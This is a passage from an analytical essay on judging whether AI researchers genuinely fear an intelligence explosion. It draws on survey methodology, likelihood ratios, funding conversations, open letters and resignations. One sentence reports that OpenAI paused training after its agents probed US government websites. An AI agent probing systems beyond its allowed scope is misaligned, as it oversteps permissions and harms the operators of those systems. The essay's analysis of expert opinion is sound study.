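Finally, people form opinions because somebody asks for them. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975". No such law existed, but 33 percent took a side. In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) concluded that much of this came from pressure to answer, which depends on how interviewers ask the question and handle "don't know". According to HuffPost, the share with an opinion in one of Bishop's experiments fell from 24 to 4 percent when people could say they hadn't thought much about the issue.

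Expertise may help less than one would hope. Sturgis and Smith (2010) found in *Fictitious issues revisited* that British people who knew more about politics were less likely to give opinions on issues that didn't exist. But people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give such opinions, especially if they had just been asked about their interest. Interest had the stronger effect. AI researchers know a lot about AI, which should help them notice when they don't understand a question about its future. But they may also feel that someone in their position ought to have an answer.

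Two-thirds of Bishop's respondents declined to take a side, even when the question didn't offer that option, so these experiments don't show that most people make up opinions. And the argument for an intelligence explosion exists, unlike the Public Affairs Act, so a researcher who first hears it at lunch can form a sincere opinion on the spot. But the asker can't assume that the researcher held that opinion before lunch or will still hold it next week.

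### Probabilities given on request

Asking for a probability may not get around politeness, even though a number is more specific than a yes. For example, one writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many users worry about AI, found machine learning researchers strangely calm. Nearly half of the respondents to AI Impacts' 2022 survey, he noted, had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. He suggested that researchers were waiting for someone else to raise the alarm, and that extinction felt too abstract to act on.

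A commenter replied that most of these researchers probably don't have a belief that a probability would describe. In the commenter's view, they distrust abstract arguments without direct evidence, so they don't normally consider extinction as a possible outcome. They will give a number when surveyed, but we can learn very little from it about what they think the rest of the time.

Researchers who are asked again should give similar numbers if the writer is right, and their numbers should wander if the commenter is. Converse tested American voters this way, using interviews with the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides on political issues, although the totals barely changed. Their answers also matched about as well after four years as after two, whereas real changes of mind should add up over time. Converse concluded that many people were answering more or less at random.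 His critics blamed vague questions, which can make someone with a settled opinion answer differently each time.

People who are confident in an answer may still change it later. Graham (2023), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, found that answers were unstable even among people who had said they were 100 percent certain of falsehoods about topics such as climate change.

The commenter probably goes too far, though. A researcher could answer zero, as Pat Hayes did when Kruel asked him. An answer of 10 percent is weak evidence that the researcher is worried, but better evidence that they don't find the idea absurd.

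### What the asker contributes

The person asking affects the result by choosing whom to talk to. *AI Safety* (2024), a blog post, describes a conversation with Jeffrey Ladish and Eli Tyre, who had publicly invited people to talk with them about AI risk. They wanted people who had heard some of the arguments and used ChatGPT but didn't see how AI could take control, and they said they would begin by explaining why they were worried themselves. This is a sensible way to collect objections, but it would be a bad way to measure opinion, because they were looking for sceptics and everyone who came knew what they believed. Someone who meets researchers at AI safety events is likely to hear mostly from people who are already worried.

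The wording can also lead people towards an answer. When HuffPost and the polling company YouGov repeated Bishop's experiment in 2013, they told some respondents that President Obama wanted to repeal the imaginary Act. In that group, 39 percent of Republicans and 3 percent of Democrats disagreed with repeal. They told others that Republicans in Congress wanted to repeal it, and 28 percent of Democrats and 4 percent of Republicans disagreed. A researcher who hears "Stuart Russell thinks this could be catastrophic, do you?" may likewise answer partly based on their opinion of Russell. The choices offered also affect the answers, as Pew Research Center points out in its advice on writing questions. "Is this a serious problem or science fiction?" has no option for a researcher who thinks it is a serious problem for the next century.

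Then the asker has to remember what people said. A clear yes from a famous professor is easier to recall than six people who changed the subject, and those who agreed are more likely to have stayed in touch. After a few years the asker may honestly report that "most researchers I talk to are worried".

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, tested an impression of roughly this kind. In 2017, after discussing it with another researcher, he predicted that at least 80 percent of the AI safety researchers at five organisations would see a more than 10 percent chance of unsolved technical safety problems permanently and drastically reducing the value of the future. When he ran a survey in May 2021, 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted his description (58 percent) gave a similar claim a probability above 10 percent. Bensinger thought the field had partly changed since 2017, but he also came to doubt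 his original estimate.

### The argument over Bensinger's survey

In his other question, Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. The answers were higher than most public estimates by people in the field. They were also higher than the answers Clarke, ac and jonasschuett got when they surveyed a similar group in August 2020 (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Both surveys went to people who already worked on the risks of AI, so neither shows what AI researchers in general believe.

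| | Bensinger | Clarke and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replies | 44 of about 117 | 75 of 135 |
| Cause of the catastrophe | AI not doing what its deployers wanted | AI in general, including misuse |
| How people answered | Wrote any probability | Chose from a list |
| Respondents who said they worked at MIRI | 5 of 27 who named an employer | 1 of 43 who named an employer |
| Median | 30% | 10% |
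| Mean | 40% | 23% |

The broader question should have produced the higher numbers, but it produced the lower ones. In the discussion that followed, people proposed several explanations.

Some suspected that researchers state lower probabilities when their names are attached. Bensinger said that someone who calls a risk small but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crackpot. One participant had twice given lower probabilities than usual, without meaning to, when discussing how soon advanced AI would arrive with people who might be put off by high ones. So courtesy can push answers down as well as up, depending on who is listening. Caution about giving high probabilities in public might explain why the public estimates were low, but not why the two surveys differ, since Clarke and colleagues' survey was apparently anonymous too.

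Bensinger himself said his views might have affected the answers. He had started the survey after an argument on the forum, so respondents who had followed the argument knew that he considered the risk high. They might have taken his opinion as a starting point or wanted his approval. He removed names before publishing the answers, so he had seen at least some of the names.

The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI, Bensinger's employer, gave a mean of 80 percent, but leaving them out lowers the overall mean only from 40 to about 35 percent. Seventeen people named no employer, and some of them may also have worked at MIRI. Bensinger also pointed out a possible bias in the other survey. Its list offered 14 options below 10 percent and only two above 90, which could have led respondents to think a low answer was normal.

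The surveys differed in too many ways to tell which of these explanations is right. But if the person asking or the list of options can noticeably change the answers of people who study the risk for a living, a researcher who has just heard the argument is probably at least as easy to influence.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an answer should count. It is the probability of getting that answer from someone who takes the risk seriously, divided by the probability of getting it from someone who doesn't. To update an estimate, multiply the odds by this ratio:

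$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{serious})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{not serious})}$$

Here is an invented example. An asker starts from a 20 percent chance that a researcher takes the risk seriously. Of the researchers who do, 90 percent would say yes when asked whether it's a real concern. Of those who don't, 60 percent would say yes anyway, for the reasons above. Among 100 such researchers, the answers would be:

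| | Yes | No | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the risk seriously | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Don't | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Everyone | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Of the 66 who say yes, 18 take the risk seriously, so a yes raises the chance that someone takes it seriously only from 20 to 27 percent. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. A no is more informative, because people who don't take the risk seriously are four times as likely to say no as people who do. A no lowers the chance to 2 in 34, or about 6 percent.

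Suppose that the asker again starts from 20 percent, and that all ten members of a small research group say yes, but they all think alike. If their answers were independent pieces of evidence, the asker could multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, which would raise the chance to about 94 percent.

But all ten were talking to the same person. Suppose that half of all askers are so likeable, or so insistent, that everybody says yes to them. When the other half ask, 80 percent of researchers who take the risk seriously say yes, and 20 percent of the rest do. Averaged over both kinds of asker, the chance of a single yes is still 90 percent for the first group of researchers and 60 percent for the second. But after ten yeses in a row, the chance that the group takes the risk seriously is only 22 percent, which is lower than after one. Ten yeses are mostly a sign that the asker is someone everybody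 says yes to, and such a person would get the same answers whatever the researchers believed.

If one of the ten says no, the asker can't be one of those people. The other nine yeses are then strong evidence, and the chance rises above 99 percent.

The exact numbers mean little, because people in a real group don't all think alike and askers don't come in just two kinds, but the problem is real. All 97 researchers in Gates's interviews spoke to the same friendly interviewer. Researchers may also share a supervisor, or have heard the same talk the week before. After ten such conversations, someone would probably learn more by having a colleague with different opinions ask the same questions than by having ten more.

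### Answers that reveal more

Some answers have a much higher likelihood ratio than 1.5. A researcher who has publicly dismissed the danger for years clearly doesn't mind disagreeing, so if she says that one step of the argument is right, courtesy is an unlikely explanation. As a made-up example, if half of the critics who accept the step would say so, but only 5 percent of those who reject it would, the ratio is 10. A 20 percent chance that she accepts the step would then rise to 71 percent, though she may still reject the argument's conclusion.

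A researcher's concern is also stronger evidence when they raise the danger before anyone asks, because the question can't have created the opinion. Pollsters apply the same idea when they let people name risks in their own words. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, cites surveys in which about 7 percent of American and 11 percent of Dutch respondents mentioned AI without a prompt. Not mentioning AI is weaker evidence, since a person can worry about it and happen to think of nuclear war first.

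A researcher who later restates the argument unprompted, with an example of his own, has at least understood it. That rules out mere vague agreement with "AI safety", but it doesn't show that he accepts the argument, since a good critic could restate it too.

A detailed objection can be more revealing than agreement. Alignment Newsletter summarises four conversations that AI Impacts held with researchers who expected AI safety to be solved "by default". One of the four was the newsletter's author. The four were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments and thought sudden jumps in capability fairly unlikely. In answer to a yes-or-no question, all four might have seemed unconcerned. Their objection shows that they know the argument, and it identifies evidence that ought to change their minds, such as a sudden jump. It doesn't show that they accept every other step, because people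 may pick the objection that is easiest to explain.

### What to ask

An asker who wants to learn what a researcher thinks should ask before explaining the argument, and should make it easy to disagree. These questions would help:

- "What, if anything, worries you about where AI is going?" This has to come first, while the researcher still doesn't know which answer the asker hopes for.
- "Have you thought much about AI that improves itself, or not really?" Many people will take the second option if somebody offers it. If the researcher says "I don't know", it's worth asking whether they have no opinion or are torn. In two American election surveys that Smith reviews, 34 and 41 percent of the people who didn't take a side were torn.
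- "How would you explain the argument to a colleague?" The answer shows which claim the researcher has in mind, and whether it includes an explosion or just better coding tools.
- "Which step do you doubt most?" Since the question assumes some doubt, nobody has to be rude to express it. Someone who takes the risk seriously can usually name a weak step too. "No, it all seems fine" may mean that the researcher is being polite or stopped following some time ago.
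- "What could happen in the next two years that would make you more worried, or less?" A researcher who can answer this has a view that events could test.
- "Would you work on it, and what would you drop to make time?" A yes to the first half is cheap, but the second half asks about a cost.

The first interviewer should write down the answers the same day, including refusals and changes of subject. A few months later, a second interviewer, preferably a known sceptic, could ask the same researchers the same questions. If a researcher tells both interviewers that the danger is real, politeness can't easily explain the answer.

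## What do funding advice, signatures and choice of work reveal?

Researchers can call a problem important without saying which other work it should take priority over. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 70 percent of respondents said society should prioritise AI safety research "more" or "much more" than it already did. In another set of questions, 54 percent called the alignment problem "very important" or "among the most important problems in the field". AI Impacts then asked how valuable it was to work on that problem today, compared with other problems in AI. The table shows the answers alongside those from 2016, which Scott Alexander listed on Slate Star Codex.

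| Value of working on the alignment problem today | 2016 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Much more than other problems in AI | 1.4% | 9% |
| More | 7% | 22% |
| The same | 28% | 39% |
| Less | 41% | 22% |
| Much less | 22% | 8% |

In 2023, 54 percent of people called the problem at least very important, but only 31 percent rated work on it more valuable than other work, and about as many rated it less valuable. At least 23 percent therefore gave the problem that rating without ranking work on it above other work.

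The 70 percent figure is weaker evidence of concern about an intelligence explosion than it seems. AI Impacts defined safety research broadly enough to include making algorithms easier to interpret and studying which policies would most benefit the public. The question didn't mention what society would have to cut. A researcher who thinks an intelligence explosion is absurd could answer "much more" because she wants doctors to understand the software they use. Grace and colleagues also asked which pace of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Slower progress would disadvantage people who work in AI, and only 35 percent chose it, while 38 percent chose faster progress.

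### Why important problems don't come first

Alexander's first, charitable explanation of the 2016 results was that researchers thought alignment could become a serious problem but saw little point in working on it yet. He also worried about a less flattering one. He estimated that half of the experts saw at least a 10 percent chance of superhuman AI within ten years, 40 percent thought the argument for an explosion more likely right than wrong, and 70 percent accepted that the problem in Stuart Russell's argument was real. Multiplying these shares suggests that 14 percent believed all three. Yet only 5 percent ranked the problem among the most important in the field, and 1.4 percent considered work on it much more valuable than other work.

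Alexander compared these researchers to people who agree that the poor need necessities more than they need luxuries themselves, but keep their money because giving it away would be a lot of work and make them look weird.

The 14 percent is very rough, as Alexander acknowledged, because he had no data on individuals. It also overstates what these people believed. Someone who gives superhuman AI a 10 percent chance within ten years thinks it probably won't arrive by then. Many of the 14 percent may have thought only that a disaster was possible, which is a good reason to want some research and keep working on something else.

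The share who considered the work less valuable fell from 63 to 30 percent between the surveys, which fits both explanations. Researchers had come to expect HLMI much sooner, as the charitable explanation supposes, but the subject had also become less embarrassing by 2023, when many prominent people signed public letters about it.

Difficulty may also matter. In 2023, 57 percent of respondents thought the alignment problem was harder than other problems in AI, and spending the next year on an important problem can be a poor use of time if nobody knows how to attack it. Russell made a similar point in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014*, saying that researchers rarely discussed the risks seriously, partly because they had no obvious framework for studying them rigorously. He also said that some colleagues saw the subject as science fiction or as an attack on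 their field, and that it would take time away from their current projects. By his account, both of Alexander's explanations were partly right.

### Naming one worry

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed people who had posted AI papers online. The survey ran in June and July 2024 and had a response rate of 7.6 percent. Its key question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted 3,718 written answers into categories.

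| Main worry | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

More of these researchers worried most about exaggerated claims about what AI can do than about AI ending humanity. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* points out that the 3 percent figure omits a larger group who worried about losing control of AI without mentioning extinction. Together, the two groups still come to only about 7 percent.

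O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology, not a potential superintelligence. They criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to put a probability on extinction, which leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Their own question avoids that problem because it didn't mention extinction. But we can't conclude from their answers that the 93 percent who didn't bring it up dismiss the danger. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry most about fake videos, because he sees them every day.

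Low shares are also normal when people have many concerns to choose from. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts each picked their top three concerns from a list of 24. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8 percent.

The Cybernews poll, in which nearly two-thirds of respondents found a major risk from self-improving AI at least somewhat plausible, also asked for the main danger of the next ten years. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 37.9 percent named malicious use, 28.2 percent named effects such as concentrated power and economic disruption, and fewer named misaligned AI. Nearly 40 percent wanted slower development of the most powerful models, and another 15.7 percent wanted a temporary halt. So people can want to slow AI down without considering an intelligence explosion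 the main danger.

### What the funder asks

Advice to a funder should reveal more about researchers' priorities than a survey answer does, because money spent on one project can't be spent on another. How much it reveals depends on what the funder asked.

| Question | What a favourable answer shows |
| --- | --- |
| "Should somebody fund this?" | The adviser thinks the work is worth something |
| "Where should the next dollar go?" | The adviser ranks the work above the alternatives |
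| "If you were worried about this, what would you fund?" | The adviser has an opinion about how to act on somebody else's worry |

A computer scientist who tells a worried donor how to spend money on AI safety has accepted the donor's premise only for the length of the conversation, so the advice doesn't show whether the scientist shares the worry. An engineer who is sure that a town will never flood can still tell a donor who fears floods which sea wall would be best.

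Advisers also have an interest in funding for their own fields. A specialist in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, will probably recommend formal verification whether she fears an intelligence explosion or has never thought about one. Her advice is therefore little evidence of whether she takes the risk seriously (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). She needn't be cynical, since she knows the strengths of her own methods better than those of other methods.

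If she instead says, "Don't fund us, give it to the economists," she has turned money away from her own colleagues, which few people do without meaning it. A sceptical professor of machine learning who tells a rich foundation that long-term AI risk isn't worth funding has also given up a possible source of grants, so he probably means it too.

### Open Philanthropy's conversations

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, began by trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the argument that AI could be dangerous. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists published notes from conversations with three senior researchers in 2014. GiveWell wrote the notes as summaries, so they mostly don't record how it worded its questions.

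GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014) records that Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, ranked the risks of very advanced AI below computer viruses and the trade-offs between privacy and data sharing. He didn't expect the AI risks to be a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years, because researchers had few incentives to build an AI that might threaten society. But he thought it made sense to consider the questions "at least a little bit".

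His interests partly explain what he recommended. He wanted more research on mining data without compromising privacy, which is close to his own field, and machine learning researchers benefit when people share more data. But his interests don't explain why he ranked advanced AI so low. He gave his own language-learning program as an example of a system that might one day become hard to understand, and he could easily have asked for money to make it safer, so his scepticism was probably sincere.

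An answer about funding can be misleading by itself, and Thomas Dietterich's might make him seem more worried about AI than he was. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), Dietterich, who later declined to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, said he would be happy to see a foundation pay for meetings on AI safety. He suggested AAAI as an excellent organiser, thought grants would interest more academics in the subject, and hoped the US National Science Foundation would eventually fund it.

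But he also said he saw no evidence that a chain reaction of self-improvement was likely, though he didn't rule it out. One of his reasons was that learning systems run out of memory. An assistant program he had worked on in the 2000s filled its disks in about a week. His safety concerns were about things like self-driving cars, medical devices, and robots that know the limits of their competence, which was his own research topic. He therefore had good reasons, unrelated to an intelligence explosion, to want safety grants.

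Dietterich also gave advice against his own interest, saying that economists and sociologists were better placed than computer scientists to study how AI affects jobs. This is good evidence that he believed it, but it concerns the labour market rather than runaway AI.

Of the three, only Russell said that the risks needed attention now. His main proposal was cheap. He wanted about a dozen researchers to work out a technical framework at a retreat lasting a week or two, and he expected them to need a few years to publish it and get useful results. He thought a fully funded research programme might be possible only after that. He wasn't a neutral adviser, since he would presumably have been invited to the retreat and was already advising a centre that studied such risks. But someone who mainly wanted money for his field would have asked for more, and sooner.

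All three men would have said yes if Open Philanthropy had asked only whether somebody should think about the danger. But one considered it urgent, another saw no evidence for an intelligence explosion, and the third ranked the danger below computer viruses.

Two other conversations began with the donor's concern about AI risk. Open Philanthropy asked Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, what effects funding AI research would have. He said that the entry of "a funder concerned about AI safety" would probably reduce the risks, even if some of the money sped up progress. Open Philanthropy also spoke with Jared Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, about how to interest physicists in AI, particularly in reducing its risks. They discussed a conference, research grants and a summer programme for undergraduates. Neither conversation shows whether the adviser was afraid of AI.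 Christiano's research is much better evidence that he took the problem seriously.

Open Philanthropy didn't publish notes from every conversation, so the three senior researchers may not be typical of those it contacted. In a 2016 post, also titled *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky reported "substantial (though far from universal) concern" among people in the field that a serious accident could happen. This is a fair description of a mixed response, but he was a funder who had just decided to make the subject a priority. The concern he reported was also about accidents in general, and his own argument didn't depend on an intelligence explosion, though he thought rapid progress would make the risks worse.

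### An act and its absence

A costly signal is an act that requires a sacrifice few people would make unless they held the belief it expresses. As an example with invented figures, suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers take the risk of an intelligence explosion seriously, and 20 percent of them give up a good job because of it. Of the other 800, 1 percent give up a good job for other reasons.

| | Give up the job | Stay | Total |
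| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the risk seriously | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Don't | 8 | 792 | 800 |
| Everyone | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

Of the 48 who leave, 40 take the risk seriously, so learning that a researcher left raises the chance that they take it seriously from 20 to 83 percent. Learning that a researcher stayed lowers it only to about 17 percent, because most of the worried researchers stay too. In a polite conversation, by contrast, we learn little from a yes and much more from a no.

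The 83 percent depends heavily on how rarely unconcerned people act the same way. If 10 percent of unconcerned people would do so because the act also brings money or attention, the chance rises only to 33 percent. People's motives for signing a letter or leaving a company therefore matter as much as what they say about it.

### What signatures commit people to

Signers of the open letter that followed the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico recommended "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial", which hardly anyone would oppose. A linked document on research priorities mentioned an intelligence explosion among many other topics, but a person could sign the letter without endorsing every topic in that document.

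Open Philanthropy didn't know whether the signers thought loss of control was worth researching, but argued that their signatures were a reason for concern either way. If they did, experts were worried. If they didn't, they had signed without comment on a question they ought to have examined, which suggested that nobody was paying proper attention. This may be a sensible argument for a funder deciding whether a field needs help. But the signatures are evidence that researchers were worried only in the first case, and Open Philanthropy couldn't tell how many signers it applied to.

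Elon Musk then gave $10 million for grants, and about 300 applicants asked for a total of nearly $100 million. Writing a proposal takes much longer than signing a letter, but applicants hope to be paid for it. The call for proposals covered legal liability, computer security and the labour market as well as control of advanced systems, so an expert on employment law could apply without having heard of recursive self-improvement. The response confirms Dietterich's prediction that grants would attract academics, and suggests that a lack of money had kept some of them away.

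In 2023, AI researchers and company leaders signed a much stronger statement. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, they called for the world to prioritise reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. That wording clearly excludes lesser harms such as biased software. But the signers didn't commit to a probability, to a view of how AI might cause extinction, or to any change in their own work. Someone who feared an engineered virus but dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion could sign it sincerely.

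The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, whose companies went on building more capable models. They may still have been sincere, if they expected less careful competitors to build the same models anyway. But they also had commercial motives for signing. A warning that AI could end humanity implies that the company's product is very powerful, and a large company may hope to influence the rules that follow. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reports that the experts it surveyed feared AI labs would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

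These motives don't all favor signing, because such a warning may also frighten customers and invite strict regulation. Still, a signature from an academic with nothing to sell is stronger evidence than one from a chief executive.

Some warnings have a legal explanation. Anthropic plans to tell potential investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*. Companies list risks before selling shares partly so that investors can't later claim they weren't warned, and a cautious lawyer could recommend including this warning without believing it.

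In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter about the speed of AI development. Their signatures are more informative than most because they earn their living from rapid progress. But the later signers risked less than the first few, since a company can't easily punish more than a thousand people at once. Their employers also openly discussed recursive improvement, as lab researchers had told Field and his colleagues a year earlier. The letter is good evidence that concern about the pace extends well beyond a few dissidents. Without a count of everyone who had the chance to sign, it can't show what share of lab employees are concerned. Signing it is also a smaller step than refusing to work on the next model.

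A paper published in September 2026 is more directly about an intelligence explosion than the 2015 letter or the 2023 statement. Its authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They urged policymakers to look into how companies are building models capable of recursive self-improvement. To sign it, they must at least think that such self-improvement could happen and that governments should pay attention to it now. They could still disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is, or whether companies should stop.

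Hinton and Bengio had been warning about AI for years, so their names on the paper add little to what we know of their beliefs. Pachocki's name is more informative because he leads research at OpenAI, which would have to answer the policymakers' questions. But he might also welcome the suggestion that OpenAI's models are close to improving themselves. The Standard reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new models in the month the paper appeared.

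### Leaving, staying and pausing

Early that September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". SMARTmania reports that he had also worked at OpenAI and accused both companies of gambling with our lives. Few people would leave a leading lab and publicly criticise two of the employers best placed to hire them again over a danger they didn't believe in. His resignation is therefore strong evidence of his own beliefs, but not of those of the colleagues he described.

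People who leave AI companies for safety reasons aren't necessarily worried about an intelligence explosion. Rosie Campbell left OpenAI in 2024 after finding it more divided internally and harder to influence. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually could leave for either reason.

Some worried researchers also stay in their jobs. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind appeared with Campbell and Ladish in a series of video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. He put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", but said he would leave if he didn't believe that his work reduced the danger. That position is coherent, so staying is weak evidence that a researcher is unconcerned. But someone who stayed only for the salary could give the same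 reason.

After Coxon resigned, a serving leader of one of Anthropic's safety teams publicly put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Speaking up like this puts researchers at a disadvantage if, as employees told Palisade, the labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. But safety researchers also have a professional interest in safety being seen as important, just as the verification specialist has in verification, so the same estimate would be stronger evidence if it came from somebody whose job is to make models more capable.

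The employees told Palisade that their fears were sincere and not marketing. That assurance is weak evidence by itself, because anyone who was marketing would say the same. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind gave a better answer when she invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her. The interviews also can't show how common such fears are, because Palisade found people through its own contacts and safety teams are over-represented.

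A company that stops work may lose a lot of money, but it may have reasons other than its researchers' beliefs. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. OpenAI also held back the release of a more powerful model. A company that thought an intelligence explosion impossible might do both to avoid lawsuits or another such incident. A long pause that no incident had prompted, while competitors carried on, would be much harder to explain unless the company believed in the danger.

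Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, thinks that companies could slow down on their own and that they exaggerate how much they need to coordinate. He may be wrong, because a company that stops may lose its influence to a less careful one. But a leader who accepts that argument can keep building at full speed while believing the danger is extreme, so a company's conduct is a poor measure of what its leaders fear.

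### How few work on safety

Many researchers consider the problem important, but few work on it. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that little technical work was being done on reducing the risks compared with the number of open questions. MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, two of the main organisations in the area, each had a budget of only about $1 million a year at the time.

One researcher's decision not to move into safety work reveals almost nothing about whether they are concerned. The behaviour of a whole field could reveal much more, but only if we knew how often concerned and unconcerned researchers make such a move. Suppose that 15 out of 1,000 researchers have moved into safety work, and that 1 percent of unconcerned researchers move for other reasons. If 20 percent of concerned researchers move, the field contains only about 26 concerned researchers. If 2 percent move, it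 contains about 500, or half the field.

Nobody knows the true rate, and Gates's follow-up can't establish it, because taking a new action at work is usually a much smaller step than changing careers. The rate also depends on funding. In 2015 applicants asked for about ten times as much as Musk had given, so a funder that rejected most of them couldn't conclude that researchers weren't interested.
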